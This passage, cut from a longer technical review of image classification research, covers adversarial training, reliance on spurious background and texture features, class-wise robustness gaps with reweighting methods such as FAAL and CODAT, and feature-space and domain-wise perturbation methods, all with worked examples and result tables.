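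Backgrounds can have the same effect. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet models on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand images, then attacked each one on test images of the same type, using the norm and budget from its original training. Models fine-tuned and tested on Mixed-Same images, whose backgrounds match the object's class, were more accurate, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack.

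Relying on the tint would lower accuracy if the correlation reversed at test time. Average accuracy under attack on an ordinary test set wouldn't reveal this, because a classifier can raise that average by using a spurious feature that is hard to perturb. This is one reason to also report worst-group accuracy under attack.

### Do spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability?

Several papers argue the opposite, that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they rely on spurious features. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) attributes the vulnerability to spurious correlation and proposes a training method that favours causal features. *CausalAdv* (2021) links the vulnerability to correlations between labels and style, and *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists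 backgrounds, colours and camera angles as possible causes. If these papers are right, removing spurious correlations should also help against attacks.

The best-known evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label well on average but that a small perturbation can reverse. The key experiment works as follows:

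1. Perturb each training image until a network assigns it to a chosen wrong class.
2. Relabel the image with that wrong class. To a person, every image in the new dataset now has the wrong label.
3. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network does much better than chance on ordinary images, even when the wrong class is always the next one in the list, so that the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the classes of those images.

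In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result but found that it doesn't cover every adversarial example. They compared each perturbation's effect on the attacked network with its effect on four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. If all the networks learned the same predictive feature, changing it should affect them all. Some perturbations barely affected the other four, which suggests that they exploited a quirk of the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs.

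Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed predictive features. Bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to transfer between networks, about 86% reverted to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

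Adversarial training protected CIFAR-10 networks against small perturbations that exploit quirks of the network. To succeed by changing predictive features instead, attackers needed a perturbation budget of about 32/255. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from removing quirks, which would not affect how much a classifier relies on image backgrounds.

A companion experiment tests whether removing non-robust features is enough to make a network robust. It rebuilds the training images from the features of an adversarially trained network and trains a new network on them with standard training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reported that the new network gained some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' reproduction, the new network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute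 the shortfall to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "spurious" for different kinds of features. Some are faint patterns that an attacker can reverse with a small perturbation, so relying on them makes a network vulnerable. Others, such as a forest or a strong tint, can take a much larger perturbation to disguise, and using them may help a network withstand attacks. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their features may be distinct from the ones that earlier researchers blamed. Adversarial training favors sturdier features over fragile ones, whether or not the sturdier ones determine the label.

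Studies of planted patterns also suggest that the two problems only partly overlap. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if a network learns a rare spurious pattern, an attacker can cause an error by adding that pattern to a test image. It also cites evidence that making networks more robust to adversarial examples makes them more vulnerable to backdoor attacks, which plant such patterns in the training data. Rare spurious patterns therefore can't explain all adversarial examples.

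Ordinary and adversarially trained networks also share some spurious features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searched for these features with a robust model and found that they misled non-robust classifiers too. One example is a bird feeder, which a classifier associates with hummingbirds.

### Shape, texture and new domains

Adversarial training may reduce reliance on texture, another spurious feature. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that it makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Adversarial training could make a network rely less on an object's texture but more on the background.

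Results on new kinds of images are consistent with this. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. These renditions change texture more than shape. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network, which also had a modified architecture, scored 22.7 points above the trend on ImageNet-R and 5.7 points above the model it was derived from.

Adversarially trained models were more stable than ordinary models of similar accuracy across neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people. They scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend for ordinary models on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on these frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively, so a user would usually have got more correct answers from the ordinary one.

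A model that prefers shape can still rely on backgrounds. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to replace backgrounds while keeping the objects intact. Training on stylised images is meant to reduce reliance on texture and background cues, but the accuracy of networks trained this way fell from 89.2% to 59.5% when the new backgrounds had strong textures.

Malik and colleagues also tested adversarially trained ResNets. These models were significantly less accurate on ordinary new backgrounds, but on backgrounds optimised to cause errors, models trained with larger perturbation budgets did better. Malik and colleagues had optimised the generated backgrounds against an ordinary ResNet-50, so part of the improvement may be because the attack transferred poorly to networks trained differently. However, the test images favour ordinary networks, because Malik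 and colleagues selected images that a group of ordinary networks classified well.

Alhamoud and colleagues asked whether resistance to attack survives a change of domain. They trained ResNet-50s on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and tested them on a domain left out of training. The adversarially trained models learned from a mixture of unaltered images and images perturbed by up to 2/255 in ℓ∞. All figures in the table are percentages:

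| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, familiar domains | Accuracy, new domain | Accuracy under attack, familiar domains | Accuracy under attack, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Ordinary | 94.7 | 80.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PACS | Adversarial | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | Ordinary | 77.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OfficeHome | Adversarial | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | Ordinary | 84.3 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
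| VLCS | Adversarial | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Ordinary | 86.7 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TerraIncognita | Adversarial | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

On the first three datasets, most of the resistance to attack carried over to the new domain, though adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five to seven points. The exception is TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Each location is a separate domain, so a new domain means new backgrounds, and accuracy under attack fell from 52.9% to 4.0%.

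The results on unaltered images don't clearly show that adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds. In a new location, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 42.6 points and the adversarially trained model's by 44.1. The adversarially trained model lost a larger share of its initial accuracy (62% compared with 49%), but its drop in log-odds was slightly smaller. The collapse under attack shows that a model that is robust in familiar settings can lose that robustness in a new one.

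### Newer models

Moayeri and colleagues studied twenty ResNets trained on a single dataset. Their results may not carry over to the encoders in many current systems, which are trained on much larger collections. *Corner Cases* cites a finding that the training data affects reliance on spurious correlations more than the training method does.

Recent studies have measured how much newer models rely on backgrounds, but without adversarial training. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large image collection without labels, was more sensitive to backgrounds on ImageNet-9 than standard convolutional networks were. The paper's own model, which masks the background before classifying the object, had a gap of only 2.4 points. But Malik and colleagues reported that DINOv2 improved performance on their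 altered backgrounds, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the test.

For vision-language encoders, which learn to match images with text, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports accuracies of 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.3 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares 18 variants of CLIP, a widely used vision-language encoder. It warns that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the background, because many errors come from confusing similar classes.

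No one seems to have published a measurement of how much adversarially fine-tuned vision-language encoders rely on image backgrounds. Running ImageNet-9 on such an encoder before and after fine-tuning would fill part of this gap, provided the comparison accounts for any change in accuracy on unaltered images.

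## Treating classes as the groups

Adversarial training also protects some classes much better than others, even when every class has the same number of training images. Treating each class as a group addresses this directly, because the joint objective then trains the network on whichever class does worst under attack. This approach requires no labels beyond the class labels.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under attack, the ordinary network got every image wrong. The other accuracies, in percent, were:

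| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

Cats lost 23.5 points on unaltered images and gained only 17.3 under attack, while cars lost 4.3 and gained 65.7.

The pattern persists in later models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed certified lower bounds on the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction, and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models. More robust models tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes, partly because doubling every class's score also doubles the gap.

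### Why hard classes lose out

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to similarity between classes. A trained network's features for cats are close to those for dogs, birds and deer, and far from those for cars and trucks. Under attack, an adversarially trained network also confuses these animals with one another most often.

Similarity explains why cats are hard to classify, but ordinary training copes with them fairly well. Xu and colleagues use a model with two Gaussian classes to show why an attack widens the gap. Here is a one-dimensional version with invented numbers. The easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The two are equally common, and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5. The classifier only has to choose a boundary between them. The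 table gives the best boundary for each objective and the resulting error rates in percent:

| Objective | Boundary | Easy class, unaltered | Hard class, unaltered | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.34 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial training | −0.08 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| Joint objective | −0.50 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

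A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for the easy class but a quarter for the hard one. At the ordinary boundary, the attack therefore adds more errors in the easy class, and adversarial training lowers the average error by moving the boundary towards the hard class. The joint objective moves it towards the easy class, which lowers the worst class's error under attack by 5.6 points compared with adversarial training and raises the average by 1.2 points.

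### From Fair Robust Learning to class-wise calibration

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), fine-tunes an adversarially trained network until no class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. It treats two kinds of error separately: standard errors, which are mistakes on unaltered images, and boundary errors, which are mistakes on images the network classified correctly before an attack altered them. FRL measures both on held-out images and raises the loss weight of any class that exceeds the tolerance.

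Reweighting did not work well for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary errors on deer, those errors fell but standard errors on deer rose. FRL can therefore also give a weak class a larger perturbation budget in training, up to 16/255. With both reweighting and larger budgets, worst-class accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.3%.

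*WAT* (worst-class adversarial training; Li and Liu, 2023) minimises the worst class's loss under attack instead. After each epoch, it measures every class's loss on validation images and sets the class's weight in proportion to exp(η × the sum of its losses so far), which is close to the exponential rule in group DRO. WAT also includes the average over all classes as an extra entry. The average can't exceed the worst class's loss, so the objective stays the same, but the extra entry keeps some weight on every class. Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst-class loss, but the bound allows a different best epoch for each class, so it doesn't guarantee that any single epoch's network does well on all of them.

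They also varied the weakest class's weight by hand. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy under attack by 23.1% and lowered the average by 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 reduced both. The range starts at half the uniform weight of 0.1, so part of the gain came from bringing the class up to uniform weight.

*CFA* (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training, 2023) adjusts the training attack for each class. It gives hard classes smaller budgets, the opposite of FRL, on the grounds that their robust features are less reliable. It also averages the network's parameters over training, because worst-class accuracy fluctuates between epochs. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), *DAFA* (2024) tunes each class's weight and budget to trade robustness between similar classes.

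### How FAAL chooses the class weights

Zhang and colleagues describe their method, Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), as the first to apply distributionally robust optimisation to this problem, though Chiu and Ma had already used CIFAR-10 classes as groups. Pethick et al. (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, had also published a three-level objective of the same kind, which raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 23% to 32%.

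FAAL adds one limit to the joint objective. With C classes, the class weights w must satisfy

KL(uniform, w) = average over classes of ln( (1/C) / w_c ) ≤ τ

At τ = 0 all classes have equal weight and FAAL reduces to ordinary adversarial training. A larger τ lets the weights move further from equality, but none can reach zero, because its logarithm would be infinite. Each training step then has four parts:

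1. Attack every image in the batch with PGD.
2. Compute each perturbed image's margin, which is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Average the margins within each class to get m_c.
3. Find the weights that maximise the sum of w_c × m_c within the limit.
4. Multiply each image's cross-entropy loss by C times its class's weight, average over the batch, and update the network.

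Zhang and colleagues limit the weights because earlier work had found that distributionally robust training without such a limit was too pessimistic and often did no better than adversarial training with equal weights. They present the limit as an alternative to the strong regularisation that Sagawa and colleagues needed. The limit addresses the pessimism but does not prevent a network from memorising its training images.

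Suppose a batch contains cats, dogs and cars with average margins of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, so the network tends to misclassify the cats and is fairly secure on the cars. With this form of the limit, the best weights are proportional to 1/(μ − m_c), where μ is a number larger than every margin. Lowering μ towards the largest margin makes the weights more unequal, and the solver stops when the divergence reaches τ. For τ = 0.5, this happens at μ ≈ 0.386:

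- The differences μ − m_c are 0.086, 0.486 and 0.886.
- Their reciprocals are 11.63, 2.06 and 1.13, which add up to 14.82.
- Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.785, 0.139 and 0.076.

Each cat image now counts 2.4 times as much as it would with equal weights, and each car image 0.23 times as much. Other limits give:

| τ | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.476 | 0.302 | 0.221 |
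| 0.25 | 0.664 | 0.211 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.785 | 0.139 | 0.076 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use τ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, one class can still receive up to 57% of the total weight, so the limit is fairly loose.

The weights depend only on the relative spacing of the margins. Margins of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 would produce the same weights as the margins in the example, so chance differences within a batch can shift the weights as much as a real gap between classes. Zhang and colleagues find that the weights vary greatly from batch to batch, although on average they favour the weak classes.

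They choose the weights by margin because cross-entropy has no upper limit and is a poor guide to how well the network has learned a class. For example, a batch of 128 contains about 13 images of one class. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.5 on 12 of them and 0.0001 on the thirteenth, that one image nearly doubles the average cross-entropy, from 0.69 to 1.35. A margin lies between −1 and 1, so the same image can raise the average margin by only about 0.08. In their fine-tuning experiments, the margin also gave better worst-class results than cross-entropy.

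Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the weighted loss exceeds the loss on an unknown class mixture with probability at least 1 − e^(−τn + O(n)), where n is the sample size. As printed, the O(n) term can cancel −τn, so the bound may guarantee nothing. The experiments are better evidence for the method.

### What fine-tuning and full training achieve

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with accuracy on the worst class in brackets, under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, at a perturbation size of 8/255.

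| Original training | Before | FRL, 80 epochs | FAAL, 2 epochs | FAAL with AWP, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.46 (24.40) | 46.97 (33.10) | 50.81 (35.70) | 52.47 (36.90) |
| TRADES | 52.51 (23.20) | 49.97 (35.40) | 50.91 (35.30) | 52.45 (35.40) |
| MART | 50.95 (22.00) | 49.19 (31.70) | 48.63 (34.00) | 50.31 (36.40) |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.18 (25.80) | 46.50 (27.70) | 49.87 (30.60) | 53.93 (37.00) |

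On the PGD-trained network, FAAL raised worst-class accuracy by 11.3 points and lowered the average by 1.65 points. Average accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 86.07% to 86.23%. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error of each class's accuracy is about 1.5 points, and the worst-class gain is far too large to be sampling noise.

With AWP the average didn't fall, but AWP is itself a way to improve robustness. The table has no network fine-tuned with AWP and equal class weights, so we can't separate the two effects. For the network in the last row, FAAL without AWP lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points, more than the 4.8 points it gained on the worst class.

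Training a smaller network from scratch with FAAL gave 49.10% (33.70%), compared with 47.38% (12.90%) for PGD training. Some of this gain may come from averaging the network's parameters, which FAAL did in the second half of training. In *CFA*'s experiments, adversarial training with parameter averaging reached 49.6% (21.3%). Compared with that fairer baseline, FAAL is about 12 points higher on the worst class and half a point lower on average.

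On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy stayed at 2% to 3% with every version of FAAL. Each class has 100 test images, so 2% and 3% differ by one image. A batch of 128 contains 1.3 images per class on average, which makes FAAL's weights very noisy. This noise can't fully explain the low accuracy, because WAT takes its weights from a validation set and also reached only 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted images not seen in training, and class weights did not help with every kind of corruption. Adding FAAL to TRADES raised worst-class accuracy under Gaussian noise from 57.26% to 62.36%, but lowered it under motion blur from 60.30% to 52.34%.

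### Class weights from a formula

Zhi and colleagues' class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT) limits the weights with the χ² divergence instead, which gives them a closed form:

w_c = (1/C) × [ 1 + √η × (R_c − R̄) / s ]

R_c is the loss of class c under attack, R̄ is the mean of the class losses, s is their standard deviation, and the constant η sets the limit. Substituting these weights into the objective gives R̄ + √η × s, so training needs no solver and minimises the average class loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes.

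With three evenly spaced class losses and η = 0.3, the weights are 0.557, 0.333 and 0.110. At η = 0.8, they are 0.698, 0.333 and −0.032. The derivation assumes that weights are never negative, but neither the formula nor the pseudocode enforces this. A negative weight makes training favor a higher loss on the easiest class. Zhi and colleagues used η = 0.3 for ResNet-18 and η = 0.8 for the larger Wide-ResNet. At 0.8, ten evenly spaced class losses would produce two negative weights.

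The two papers' results for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, again under AutoAttack, are:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Zhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.38 (12.90) | 47.01 (18.80) |
| TRADES | 49.05 (20.70) | 49.52 (24.50) |
| CFA with TRADES | 50.10 (26.50) | |
| WAT | 46.16 (30.70) | 46.80 (30.90) |
| FAAL | 49.10 (33.70) | |
| CODAT | | 46.57 (32.30) |

The two papers report nearly the same results for WAT, but their worst-class results for PGD training differ by six points, so gains over PGD training depend a good deal on which paper's baseline is used. Zhi and colleagues didn't compare CODAT with FAAL or CFA, and the two papers used different training schedules. CODAT beats WAT by only 1.4 points on ResNet-18, about one standard error, and by 3.1 points on the Wide-ResNet.

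On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CODAT raised worst-class robust accuracy from PGD training's 31.93% to 38.55%, while the average fell from 47.27% to 46.27%. On STL-10, a ten-class photo collection, the worst class rose from 5.75% to 13.25%, but the average fell further, from 33.88% to 29.54%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class went from 1% to 2%. Worst-class robustness can therefore rise substantially with little loss in the average, but so far mainly on datasets with ten classes and plenty of images of each.

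Changing the labels is another approach. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that enhanced labelling improved robustness by 53.50% over standard adversarial training but reduced class imbalances by only 5.73%.

### Balanced classes with unbalanced backgrounds

None of these experiments tests a spurious attribute, and equal accuracy across classes is weak evidence that a classifier ignores one. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would be equally accurate on both classes, so class weights would have no accuracy gap to correct.

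FAAL's weight step would work just as well with the four Waterbirds groups in place of classes, if each batch contained the same number of examples from every group.

Moayeri and colleagues' tinted CIFAR-10 images would make a good first test. One network could train with a weight for each class and another with a weight for each combination of class and tint. Comparing their accuracy under attack on images with the rarer tint would show how much protection class weights alone provide.

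## Perturbing learned features or whole domains

If a network's training images of waterbirds on land show only mallards and loons, group weights and small pixel perturbations don't prepare it for a new kind of bird, such as a gull. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to larger changes like this by perturbing the network's learned features, sharing one perturbation across a whole domain, or directing perturbations at unreliable features. Their papers measure accuracy on new kinds of data but not under an attack on the input.

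### A perturbation radius for each group

A ResNet-50 turns an image x into 2,048 numbers, its features z(x), and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class. The hierarchical method of Jo and colleagues leaves the image alone and perturbs the features. It minimises

max over groups g of the average within g of [ max over ‖z′ − z(x)‖ ≤ ε_g of L(z′, y) ]

where L(z′, y) is the loss when the final layer receives z′ instead of z(x). The method is hierarchical because both the proportions of the groups and the examples within each group can change. It can also limit how far the proportions move, but Jo and colleagues drop that limit because they judge models by their worst group.

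The radius for a group with n_g training images is ε_g = ε/√n_g. The method lets small groups vary more because a small sample represents its group less reliably. The 56 waterbirds on land get about 7.9 times the radius of the 3,498 landbirds on land. On CelebA, blond men get 7.2 times the radius of non-blond women.

Each training step works as follows, for a batch of one image:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probabilities, draw an image from it and compute its features.
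2. Move the features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If they are now further than ε_g from their starting point, project them back to that distance.
4. Update the group's weight and then the network as in group DRO, using the loss on the perturbed features.

This takes much less computation than a pixel attack because step 2 needs a gradient only through the final layer. Jo and colleagues prove the same convergence bound as Chiu and Ma, but with the additional assumption that the features stay fixed while the final layer trains.

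With two classes, as in all of Jo and colleagues' experiments, the worst perturbation has a simple form. Let m be the score of the true class minus the score of the other class, and let D be the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer. If the radius is an ℓ2 distance, the worst perturbation lowers m by exactly ε_g × D for every image in the group, and the loss becomes

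ln( 1 + e^−(m − ε_g D) )

Suppose D = 2 and m = 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.313. A radius of 0.2 for waterbirds on land raises it to 0.437. Landbirds on land have a radius of only 0.025, which raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.327. The method therefore encourages wider margins in small groups.

However, a single gradient step may not reach the full radius. Its length is proportional to one minus the probability of the true class. An image whose true class has a probability of 99% therefore moves a fiftieth as far as one whose true class has a probability of 50%, unless the projection shortens the longer move.

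Sagawa and colleagues' C/√n adjustment depends on group size in the same way, but it changes only the group weights because it adds a constant to each group's loss. A feature perturbation also changes how much each image in the group contributes to the update. Jo and colleagues tuned both C and ε.

### Why the method minimises an upper bound

The hierarchical ambiguity set contains distributions over images and measures distances between images in feature space. Finding the worst distribution in the set directly would mean searching for images that produce particular features. As with the joint objective, Staib and Jegelka's theorem reduces the problem to finding the worst allowed change to each image. Jo and colleagues then search over all feature vectors within the radius instead of over images. Some of these vectors may not correspond to any image, so the maximum over vectors is at least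 as large as the maximum over images.

The training objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst loss over the original set. A low value guarantees a low worst loss, but the classifier may be trained on features that no image could produce. Jo and colleagues expect this gap to be negligible because deep features seem to fill a region with volume instead of lying on a thin surface, though they acknowledge that this is hard to prove. At least some of the extra vectors are easy to identify, because a ResNet-50's final features are averages of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, but the algorithm can push a feature below zero.

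### Tests in which the rare group changes

Jo and colleagues built three datasets whose smallest group differs between training and testing:

- In shifted Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in training, and seabirds such as gulls and puffins in testing.
- In shifted CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing.
- Coloured MNIST asks whether a red or green digit is below five, and colour is the spurious attribute. In the shifted version, the red digits labelled five or above are rotated by 90 degrees in testing.

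The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the spread over three runs for the shifted datasets. Both Waterbirds columns use corrected species labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA, original | CelebA, shifted | Coloured MNIST, original | Coloured MNIST, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 94.1 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 89.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 73.1 | 65.9 ± 8.2 |
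| Hierarchical method | 95.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 90.4 | 72.1 ± 2.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |

The method's advantage on the original datasets is about one point or less, and 0.2 points on Waterbirds with its usual labels. On the shifted datasets, the advantage is 2.0 points for Waterbirds, 12.3 for CelebA and 5.9 for coloured MNIST. The coloured MNIST result is the least certain, because group DRO's accuracy varied by more than 5.9 points between runs.

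Shifted CelebA contains a second spurious feature, glasses. In training, every man with glasses has non-blond hair, and the four groups don't separate people with glasses from people without them. Wider margins for blond men could help, because glasses would then have to change the score more to flip the prediction.

The spread across runs doesn't include the uncertainty from a small test group. CelebA's usual test set has 180 blond men, most without glasses. If the shifted group comes from that set, it has fewer than 90 images, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 5 points or more. Both methods are tested on the same images, so the comparison between them is more precise, but the size of the gain is still rather uncertain.

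Choosing ε is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the rare group will change. Jo and colleagues use t-SNE to place each group's images along a line according to their features. They hold out the top fifth and the bottom fifth in turn, and choose the ε that gives the best accuracy on the held-out images of the smallest group. For waterbirds on land, one end of the line had mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones. The procedure needs no test data, but in a group of 56 images each held-out fifth contains only 11.

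They also tried a single Wasserstein ball around the whole training set, with the same distance between features. This gave much lower worst-group accuracy at every radius. The single ball lacks both the group weights and the larger radius for small groups, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Giving every group the same radius while keeping the group weights would show whether dividing by √n_g matters.

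### Why a bound on features doesn't bound pixel attacks

Jo and colleagues report no attacks on the input in their main experiments or appendices. Their training makes the final layer robust to small changes in the features, but a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features.

*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) shows how to convert a robustness radius for features into one for pixels. Suppose the prediction can't change while the features stay within a distance R of their original values. If the encoder, meaning the layers before the features, can stretch the distance between two images by at most a factor of K (its Lipschitz constant), then a pixel perturbation has to be larger than R/K to change the prediction. Zeng and colleagues build their encoder from layers that preserve distances, so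 K = 1 and the two radii are equal.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has no such limit. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, describes the effective constant of modern encoders as typically very large, so that a perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can change the features by orders of magnitude more than that.

Even K = 1 would give little protection at the radii Jo and colleagues use. The largest radius they tried for the smallest group was 96/255, or about 0.38. A standard ResNet-50 input image has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 2/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3.0. If the radius is also measured in ℓ2, the encoder would have to shrink that perturbation eightfold to keep the change in features within the radius.

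The radius also has no fixed meaning. If the earlier layers double every feature and the final layer halves its weights, the network computes the same function and every pixel attack works as before. But D is half as large, so a feature perturbation of the same radius does half the damage. Training can therefore reduce the loss under feature perturbations without making the network harder to attack. An ℓ2 penalty on the parameters discourages some rescaling but doesn't fix how distances between features relate to distances between pixels.

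A joint objective could use both kinds of perturbation. For example, each training step could attack the pixels with PGD and then lower the margin by ε_g × D. Lowering the margin would add almost no computation, and it might help with new kinds of bird that pixel changes within the attack's budget can't produce.

### One perturbation for a whole domain

A domain is a part of the data that shares a source or setting, such as sketches or photographs taken on grass. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed domain-wise adversarial training, which adds the same perturbation to every image in a domain:

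min over θ of the sum over domains d of [ max over ‖δ_d‖ ≤ ε of the average within d of L(θ; x + δ_d, y) ]

This attacker is weaker than the one in ordinary adversarial training, which Xin and colleagues consider an advantage. Photographs of animals on grass share a green background, but the animals differ in shape and position, so applying the same perturbation to every photograph should mainly disturb the background.

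The algorithm keeps one perturbation per domain throughout training. At each step it draws a batch from a domain, moves that domain's perturbation one gradient step to raise the batch's loss, and projects it back to the budget. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the network. The objective sums the domains' losses, so it gives no extra weight to the worst domain.

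Xin and colleagues derived the method from a comparison with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same final layer is optimal in every domain. This is difficult to solve exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to ordinary training. To compute the penalty, IRMv1 multiplies the network's output by a number w and measures how quickly each domain's loss changes as w moves away from 1. If scaling the output would lower the loss in some domain, the final layer is not optimal there.

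The similarity shows up when the perturbations are small. For two classes, let f be the network's output, ∇f its gradient with respect to the pixels, and r the predicted probability of the first class minus its true value of 1 or 0. With an ℓ2 budget, each method approximately adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss in a domain:

| Method | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ε × average of ‖r∇f‖ |
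| Domain-wise adversarial training | ε × ‖average of r∇f‖ |
| IRMv1 | λ × (average of r × f)² |

In adversarial training, every image's gradient adds to the penalty. In the domain-wise version, gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, leaving only what the images have in common. IRMv1 also averages over the domain before taking the size of the result. For a ReLU network, f equals ∇f multiplied by the image, plus a constant that depends on the image. Xin and colleagues therefore describe the IRMv1 penalty as the square of a reweighted domain-wise penalty, apart from that constant.

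The two penalties can still differ. For example, suppose a domain has two images, one from each class, and a linear classifier labels both correctly with outputs f of 2 and −2. The errors r are −0.12 and 0.12, so the gradients cancel and the domain-wise penalty is zero. The product r × f is −0.24 for both images, so IRMv1 adds a penalty of 0.057λ. Xin and colleagues prove a closer match only when each domain contains a single image and the perturbation is a small multiple of that image. Such a perturbation need not be the worst one.

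They tested the method on coloured MNIST, on PACS and TerraIncognita, and on NICO, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts. The table gives accuracy in percent on domains left out of training:

| Dataset | ERM | Adversarial training | Domain-wise | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 58.5 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.0 |
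| PACS | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 36.8 |

Only the gain on coloured MNIST is large, and it depends on using images from the test domain to choose the model. When Xin and colleagues chose models on the training domains instead, domain-wise training scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. This change lowered the accuracy of domain-wise training from 47.5% to 10.2% on the domain where the colours reverse. Someone with no labelled images from the new domain would have to choose models on the training domains.

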